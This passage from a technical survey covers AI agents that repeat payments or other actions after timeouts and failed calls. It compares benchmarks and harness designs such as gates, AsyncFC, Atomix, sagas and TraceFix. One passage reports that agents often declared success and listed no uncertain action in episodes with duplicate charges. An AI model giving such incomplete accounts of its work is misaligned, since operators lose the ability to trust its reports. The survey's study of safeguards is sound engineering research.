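When Li added the client library layer that automatically and silently resends failed requests, exactly-once success for the four models fell from 72% to 50%. When a response was lost, the request had already taken effect, and the layer sent it again before the model saw anything.

Ordinary task success stayed at 100% for all four models because the required post or charge was there at the end. A benchmark that checks only task completion would not have detected the damage.

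Adding five sentences of advice to the prompt, including reminders to check first, raised the weakest model's exactly-once success from 59% to 67%. The advice barely changed the results for the frontier models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked first.

A more elaborate guard in the harness attached keys where the service accepted them, ran the queries itself and blocked repeats that it couldn't verify. It raised the weakest model to 76% but made GPT-6 Sol do worse when requests were still in flight. After being told that the guard would verify before any identical retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help in 3% of episodes instead of 12%. Its rate of late-effect duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard's query couldn't detect in-flight requests either.

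Li's upper limit for any client-side method comes from a guard with information about every request in flight. The guard reached 87%, and nearly all the remaining duplicates were double deliveries of writes that don't accept a key. Duplicate rates varied little with the harness, ranging from 26% to 30% across three production command-line agents and Li's minimal loop.

Agents seldom reported the problem. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent said it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Many of the duplicates were double deliveries, which the agent had no means of noticing, so these figures don't measure dishonesty, but a company can't rely on the agent's final report to find double payments.

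When Li tested six models without the sentence asking for exactly-once behaviour, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a query can resolve and from 58% to 71% on late effects. Few real instructions contain such a sentence, so in this respect the main results make the agents look better than they would in real use.

### Other benchmarks of duplicate effects

Li compares LIMBO with three other studies from 2026. One is Sun's *Did It Happen?*, which gives agents the same timeout whether or not the call took effect. Li reports that the five models in that study, working on 81 software-engineering templates, retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. The frontier models Li tested did much better after lost responses, but they could check the status of most writes and had been told to act exactly once.

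IdempotencyBench, by Gopnal Swamy, also counts effects in a hidden ledger. Its agents are scripts, so it shows how a retry scheme changes the effects but not what a language model would choose. Swamy argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that executes the calls, not on the prompt, and found that idempotency keys prevent duplicate effects only if they stay the same across retries.

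Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a harness that checks whether a call took effect before retrying it. They used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks in 300 simulated runs. At the highest fault level, the harness reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison favours the harness because the baseline prompt told the model to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

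In a separate test on one task, they found that retrying blindly led to duplicates in about 42% of runs and success in about 58%. The figures were about 28% and 72% for checking and then retrying, and about 20% and 80% for checking without ever retrying. They conclude that checking matters more than retrying.

All of these studies find that blind retries cause duplicates, but they differ on how much checking before a retry helps. When Li rebuilt the check-before-retry harness of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues in LIMBO, the harness changed exactly-once success by at most three percentage points for any of the four models. This is probably because models that already check gain nothing from a harness that checks for them, and neither check can detect a request still in flight.

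Results also depend on how many actions an agent can take. In one of RetryBench's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could make only one decision after a timeout, and it left the outcome unresolved in all 128 cases. In LIMBO, the same model could make up to 40 calls, and it duplicated the action in 65% of late-effect episodes. The tasks also differ, but a model that declines to retry when asked once may still retry a few steps later.

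### Failures that nobody injected

All the tests so far used artificial faults. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) looked at failures that arose naturally in recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. Agents in AppWorld write blocks of code that make several calls. If a block crashes partway, the calls before the crash have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again.

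Trofimov and Novikov replayed a sample of 200 such episodes and compared the apps' databases before and after. In 143 of them, they could confirm that part of the block had taken effect and could judge what followed. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of these 143. After weighting the sample to match the whole collection, the estimated rate of harm was 24.6%. About two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect. The rest deleted the user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product.

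These failures differ from timeouts because the completed writes were already in the database, where the agent could have looked them up. The rate also doesn't carry over to deployment, because nearly all the confirmed cases come from a shopping app and most of the models are older ones such as GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b.

The study tests a simple trace rule that a monitor might use, which reports a violation if the agent's next block repeats a call that had already succeeded. The rule was right in 91% of its reports and found 75% of the repeated effects. It found only 41% of all harm, because it can't detect harm that involves no repeated call, such as a first deletion or a first wrong order.

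Keys worked less well here than in LIMBO. In a pilot with 17 episodes, gpt-oss-20b had to give every operation an identifier, but harm didn't noticeably decrease because the model gave the same operation a new identifier after rewriting its code. Identifiers computed from each call's content would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 episodes, they would also have matched writes that the task required, for example when an agent had emptied the cart and needed to add the same product again.

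## Enforcing rules while calls are in flight

A gate compares each proposed call with the trace so far and refuses the call if it would permanently violate a rule. This works if the agent proposes one call at a time. But suppose the agent proposes two refunds for the same order in one turn, and the harness handles them concurrently:

1. The gate checks the first refund. The trace contains no refund, so the call passes.
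2. The gate checks the second refund before the harness has recorded the first. The trace still contains no refund, so this call passes too.
3. The harness sends both calls, and the company pays twice.

Both checks were correct for the trace they used, but that trace was out of date by the time the second call ran. This is a race between the check and the action. Agent-C avoids it by never having two calls open at once, but a gate that allows parallel calls has to prevent it some other way.

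### Reserving a place before sending the call

The gate can prevent the race by checking and recording each call in one indivisible step. When it admits the first refund, it moves the single-refund rule's automaton from "no refunds" to "one refund" before checking the next proposal. The second refund would move the automaton to "more than one", so the gate blocks it.

The trace now contains a call that hasn't happened yet. If the payment service rejects the refund, perhaps because the customer's card has expired, the gate will count a payment that nobody received and refuse the next legitimate attempt. It's better to treat the record as a reservation. The gate confirms the reservation when the service reports success and cancels it when the service reports that the refund had no effect and can't have one later.

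After a timeout the gate has neither report, so it has to keep the reservation. In the refund run, the gate would then refuse the second refund at 6 s and prevent the double payment. But if the network had lost the first request, the customer would get no money until someone found out what had happened. If the service honours idempotency keys, a retry with the original key is safe, so the gate can let it share the first attempt's reservation.

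An unanswered call should count towards a limit because it may have taken effect, but it shouldn't satisfy a prerequisite until a response confirms that it did. A pending refund therefore uses up the one refund the rule allows, but a pending `verify` doesn't permit a refund.

### Admitting a batch

Suppose the gate ignores this and records every call as done when it admits it. If it looks at `verify` before `refund`, both calls pass the verification rule, although the payment may happen before the identity check. A gate for parallel calls should instead consider every order in which the effects could occur:

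- If no serialization of the run so far plus the new calls permanently violates a rule, the gate admits the calls together. It also has to consider serializations that leave out unanswered calls, since those calls may have no effect.
- If some serialization violates a rule, the gate looks for an order that prevents this. It sends one call, holds the others and checks them again when the first has returned.
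- If no order helps, the gate refuses one or more of the calls.

The gate can keep the set of states that the rule's automaton might be in, instead of listing the serializations. A monitor does the same when it works through consistent cuts.

In the first turn of the refund run, the agent proposes `verify` and `refund`. Refunding first would permanently violate the verification rule, so the gate can't admit the two calls together. It sends `verify` and holds `refund`. When the "ok" arrives at 2 s, the gate checks the refund again and sends it. If the answer had been "no match", the gate would have blocked the refund.

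This keeps money from unverified customers, but the model still requested the refund before seeing the result of the check. If the company wants the agent itself to wait, the gate should refuse `refund` immediately with an error message. The model can then request it again after reading the "ok".

Suppose the payment service times out as before, and the agent then proposes a second refund together with a notification. Reordering the calls doesn't help, because the order of two refunds doesn't affect whether they break the single-refund rule. The gate has to refuse the second refund unless it carries the first one's key. The notification can't permanently violate any of the three rules, so the gate would let it through. A careful designer would still make the gate hold the notification until the service has confirmed a payment, because sending it too early would leave the refund without a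 notification after it.

The easiest way to impose an order is to run every call serially, but then independent lookups have to wait for each other.

### Scheduling by declared reads and writes

AsyncFC, the layer that Feng and colleagues built between model and tools, keeps dependent calls in order and runs the rest in parallel. It handles a call as follows:

1. The model writes a call. AsyncFC immediately returns a placeholder for the result, called a future, and puts the call in an admission queue. The model can carry on writing.
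2. The call leaves the queue when it reaches the front and AsyncFC knows which resources it touches. If a resource's path depends on an earlier result, the call waits for that result, and so does everything behind it in the queue.
3. AsyncFC compares the call's declared reads and writes with those of earlier calls that are still unfinished. If they conflict, the new call waits for the earlier ones.
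4. The call runs. AsyncFC inserts its result into the model's context between turns, or when the model explicitly asks for it.

If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels every later call that depends on it, but no others. It treats functions without declarations as conflicting with everything, so by default all calls run serially, in the order the model wrote them. Even then AsyncFC saves some time, because the model writes its next call while the previous one is still running.

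Let T_LLM be the total time the model spends writing, T_tool the sum of all the calls' durations, and T_cp the duration of the longest chain of calls that depend on each other. The greatest possible speedup over serial execution is

R = (T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp).

For example, if the model writes for 10 seconds and makes four independent calls of 5 seconds each, the total time could fall from 30 seconds to 10. If each call must wait for the one before it, the total can fall only to 20. The model can achieve these best-case times only if it can write its next calls without seeing the earlier results.

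Feng and colleagues measured the real gain on 150 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They used GPT-4o and added a five-second delay to every function because the benchmark's functions return almost instantly.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Speed relative to serial calls |
|---|---|---|
| one call per turn, serial | 68.0% | 1 |
| ordinary parallel calls | 67.3% | between 1.06 and 1.10 |
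| AsyncFC without declarations | 70.7% | between 1.06 and 1.10 |
| AsyncFC with declarations, one call per turn | 69.3% | about 1.25 |
| AsyncFC with declarations, parallel calls | 66.0% | about 1.25 |

The differences in tasks solved are not statistically significant. When a language model instead of people wrote the declarations, AsyncFC was 1.22 times as fast as ordinary parallel calling.

They also tested AsyncFC with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs from public repositories. They used simple rules to derive the declarations from each shell command. Any command that ran Python or a test suite locked the whole repository, because it might access any file.

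| Set-up | Bugs fixed | Speed relative to serial execution |
|---|---|---|
| serial execution | 79.0% | 1 |
| parallel execution within each turn | 79.0% | 1.04 |
| AsyncFC | 79.3% | 1.40 |

These results are better evidence about speed than about safety. For the SWE-bench comparison, Feng and colleagues made the ordinary parallel version apply its effects in the model's order, which prevented races. On the other benchmark, ordinary parallel calling had no such protection and solved about as many tasks as serial calling, which suggests that harmful races were rare in those tasks.

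AsyncFC doesn't check temporal rules. `verify` and `refund` have no conflict in their reads and writes, so AsyncFC would run them at the same time. A developer can create a conflict by declaring an extra resource, such as "customer verified", which `verify` writes and `refund` reads. AsyncFC would then run the two calls in the order the model listed them, so it would still pay the refund before the check if the model listed `refund` first. The developer also has to make `verify` fail with an error when the customer doesn't match, because AsyncFC would treat "no match" as an ordinary result and go on to the refund.

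Futures make it harder to enforce the rule that the model must see the "ok" before it requests a refund. AsyncFC deliberately lets the model continue before results arrive, so a company that wants its agent to wait should have `verify` return its result directly rather than as a future.

### Releasing effects in order

A harness can also start several calls at once and control only the moment at which their effects become visible. Khan describes a commit-order sequencer that does this. The calls run concurrently and finish in any order, but the sequencer releases a call's effect only when that call and all the calls before it have finished. If call i finishes at time cᵢ, the effect of call k comes out at

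max(c₀, c₁, …, cₖ).

Each later call adds another finish time to the list, which can't lower the maximum, so no call releases its effect before an earlier one does. For example, three calls that finish after 5, 2 and 3 seconds all release their effects at 5 seconds, in the order they were issued. Running them serially would take 10 seconds.

The sequencer works only with tools that can finish their work without making its effect visible, such as one that composes an email and sends it later. The payment service in the refund run pays whenever it processes a request, so the sequencer can't hold back a finished refund. Khan also calls the repaired executor in the LangGraph test a sequencer, but that executor ran the calls one at a time.

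The sequencer also restores the order in which the model listed the calls, even if that order breaks the rules. If an early call never finishes, the sequencer releases nothing that comes after it.

### Holding effects until earlier work is finished

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, hold effects back for a whole group of calls at once. Such a group is called a transaction, and its effects should all stand or all be cancelled. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the email shouldn't go out. Atomix, their runtime, works in four steps:

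1. While the calls run, an adapter around each tool records which resources the call reads and changes.
2. When none of the calls is still open, the harness seals the transaction, and the agent can't add anything more to it.
3. The transaction waits until no earlier transaction can still affect any of its resources.
4. Atomix then commits the transaction and releases the effects it has held back. If something went wrong, it discards those effects and tries to undo any that have already happened.

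The waiting condition uses numbers. Each transaction T has a number e(T), which gives its place in the intended order. Each resource r has a frontier, and the harness may raise it to e only when every transaction that touches r and has a number below e has finished. T can commit when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T reads or changes.

Transactions that touch different resources don't wait for each other.

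Atomix handles an effect according to whether it can be undone. A hotel booking happens immediately, and Atomix cancels it if the transaction fails. A change to a local file waits until the transaction commits. An email or a bank transfer also waits, and while it waits the model gets a message that the call is queued.

If `verify` and `refund` belong to one transaction, Atomix holds the payment until the identity check has returned. Just before the commit, it can run a check supplied by the developer. A monitor for temporal rules would work well here because it could check all the transaction's calls while the payment can still be stopped.

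Timeouts are harder to handle. The harness can raise the frontier for the customer's order only after confirming that no earlier work on the order can still arrive. It can't confirm this if an earlier refund request has timed out, so in the refund run it would have to wait until 90 s. If it raises the frontier sooner, the guarantee no longer holds. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a hung agent can block progress until the harness times out.

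Atomix was tested on three kinds of problem. The first was recovery from faults, using GPT-4.1 on retail tasks from τ-bench. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the calls did almost as well, with 16, and the other methods completed at most 7% of the tasks.

One test of Atomix had four agents try to cancel or change the same orders. Without protection, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. A lock around each single call hardly helped, because each agent released the lock between reading an order and changing it. A lock around the whole workflow prevented every conflict but made agents wait 112 ms on average. Atomix prevented every conflict without waiting, by making an agent redo its work if the order had changed since the agent read it.

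In the third test, a workflow failed at a point where it should not send its email. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails, and it sent all 500 valid emails in a control test. When the developer had wrongly classified email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

Atomix's advantage is smaller when simpler methods are set up well. In a synthetic test that combined all of these problems at a fault rate of 10%, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 81% for the workflow lock and 82% for a method that rechecks data before writing. Neither difference is statistically significant. Atomix depends on correct adapters and runs in a single process, so it doesn't yet cover agents on several machines.

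### Undoing effects afterwards

A harness can instead let effects happen and undo them if a later step fails. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this idea to groups of agents, based on sagas, a database technique from 1987. It pairs each operation with a compensating one, such as a booking with a cancellation. When a step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the steps that already succeeded.

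Compensation restores the state of the world, at least approximately, but it doesn't remove anything from the trace. If the company notices the double payment in the refund run and takes one payment back, the trace contains two refunds and a reversal. The second refund completed a bad prefix of the single-refund rule, so the rule remains violated.

This is the right verdict if the company wants to know whether the agent ever paid twice, which can matter because the customer may have spent the money and the bank may have charged a fee. If the company cares only about the final balance, it needs a different rule, such as "when the run ends, refunds minus reversals are at most one". This rule has no bad prefix, so a gate can't use it to block the second payment.

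Compensation also fails for irreversible effects. In the email test by Mohammadi and colleagues, a harness that relied on compensation sent 400 of the 500 invalid emails.

Reversing a call also works poorly while the call is still in flight. If the harness had tried to reverse the first refund after the timeout at 5 s, the payment service would have had nothing to reverse, and the payment would still have gone out at 90 s. The harness would have to keep the reversal ready until it received the outcome of the payment.

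When a system undoes one step, it may also have to undo later steps that relied on it. Khan tested this with a planner agent, an executor that acted on the plan and a supervisor that could withdraw it. In 600 sessions across three models, the supervisor withdrew 120 plans. Without protection, the executor's result remained in all 120 cases, even though the plan it relied on had been withdrawn. A runtime that tracked which results depended on which plans removed all 120 results. This works for results in a shared store, but it can't undo an email the executor has already sent.

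### What it costs to protect shared data

In Khan's flight-booking example, the trip date changes while an agent is drafting the reservation, so the agent needs protection from the time it reads the date until it writes the reservation. Two standard methods provide this. With locking, an agent reserves the data before reading it, and no other agent can use the data until the first one finishes. With snapshot isolation, agents work without locks, but when an agent tries to write, the runtime checks whether the data it read has changed. If so, the runtime rejects the write and the agent has to start again.

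A rejected write wastes a whole generation, so locking and snapshot isolation could be very expensive for language models. Khan measured their costs in 900 sessions with GPT-4o and 900 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, divided between three workloads. Locking cost about the same as no protection on two of them. On the third, in which three agents handled a support ticket in stages, it cost 62% more with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude. Snapshot isolation had no detectable extra cost in these comparisons. In a more sensitive comparison of matched GPT-4o sessions, it used about 8% more tokens on one workload.

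Under snapshot isolation, agents use more tokens when the runtime rejects writes more often. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini and much heavier competition for the data, the percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the rejection rate, or roughly one repeated generation per rejection. At that ratio, agents use about 11% more tokens if the runtime rejects one write in ten.

These figures understate the overhead. On a workload where an editor and a reviewer always read the same document at the same time, both methods discarded the reviewer's work in every session, and overhead was low partly because nobody redid it. Snapshot isolation also allowed stale reads in 3% of the support-ticket sessions, compared with 33% without protection, because the runtime didn't check an agent that only read data and passed on its decision.

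Khan proved four guarantees with a program verifier, first for abstract models and then for executable code, but tested them to different degrees:

| Guarantee | How Khan tested it |
|---|---|
| no agent writes on the basis of data that has since changed | live agents, two model families |
| no result survives the withdrawal of a step it relied on | recorded sessions of live agents, three model families |
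| effects come out in the order of issue | artificial schedules, and real models' calls with simulated effects |
| no call goes to a tool that has changed or disappeared since the agent chose it | artificial schedules only |

Only the LangGraph test used real models' calls, and it ran them one at a time. A sequencer that lets calls run concurrently is therefore supported by a proof and artificial tests, but no live agent has used one. The proofs also assume that the programming language's locks work correctly.

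### Checking every interleaving before deployment

Unlike the methods so far, which act while the agents run, *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for ordering errors beforehand. A language model reads a description of the task and designs a protocol, which lists the agents, the resources they must lock and the messages they may send each other. The language model then writes each agent's steps as a small program. The model checker TLC explores every interleaving of these programs and every choice the agents could make, within set bounds such as at most three waiting messages per channel. If TLC finds an error, it returns the steps that led there, and the language model uses them to repair the protocol.

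TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that the agents never all get stuck, and that all locks are released and all messages read by the end. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt for 30 of 48 tasks and needed at most four repairs for the others. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, but no check took longer than a minute. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed immediately. The errors came from messages, for example when a coordinating agent stopped before another agent had finished retrying.

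When the agents run, each gets its part of the protocol in its prompt, and a monitor rejects any lock or message that the protocol doesn't list. Xia and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, using GPT-5 mini in 432 runs each:

| Set-up | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| protocol in the prompt, without the monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
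| a mediator carries out all locking and messaging | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| agents coordinate by chat | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Xia and colleagues claim on their project page that the monitored version does at least as well as the alternatives on every metric, but that isn't true for how often runs got stuck.

An experiment measured the effect of verification itself by running 15 tasks with both the repaired protocols and versions that had failed the check. Repair reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%.

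Runs with a verified protocol can still get stuck because the monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps. An engineer could add the verification rule to TLC's list of checks and prove that the protocol never allows payment before an identity check. But an agent that skipped a step in its prompt could still pay too early, and the monitor wouldn't detect it, so the proof would need to be paired with a gate that enforces the order.

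### The limits of serial execution

Running one call at a time is a good choice for many agents. Parallel execution within turns made the SWE-bench agent only 4% faster, and a serial harness has no parallel calls to put in order, so it needs no declarations or adapters. It also avoids the race inside the gate, as long as it checks each call just before sending it.

To see what remains, suppose the agent in the refund run makes one call per turn and waits for each answer. The identity check returns at 2 s. The agent requests the refund at 3 s, gets a timeout at 8 s and tries again at 9 s. The second request returns at 10 s, and the agent notifies the customer at 11 s. The payment from the first request goes out at 93 s.

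The identity check now comes before both payments, and the second refund comes before the notification. Only the first payment is still uncertain, and it can fall in any of three places after the check. The run has three serializations instead of eight:

| Rule | Violations in the original run | Violations in the serial run |
|---|---|---|
| verification rule | 2 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| notification rule | 5 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
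| single-refund rule | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

Running calls one at a time resolves the problem with the verification rule, but the company still pays twice, and the late payment still comes after the only notification. The harness controls when it sends a call and how long it waits, but not when the payment service acts.

Double delivery is also unaffected, because the harness sends only one request and only the service can recognize the copy.

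Each harness serializes only its own calls. Suppose a customer asks for the same refund by chat and by email, and a different agent handles each request. Each agent verifies the customer, checks that its own trace contains no refund, and then pays. Once the agents have sent their notifications, both traces satisfy all three rules, but the customer has received two refunds for one order. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve the refund in a shared record before sending it, or the payment service has to refuse a second refund on the same order.
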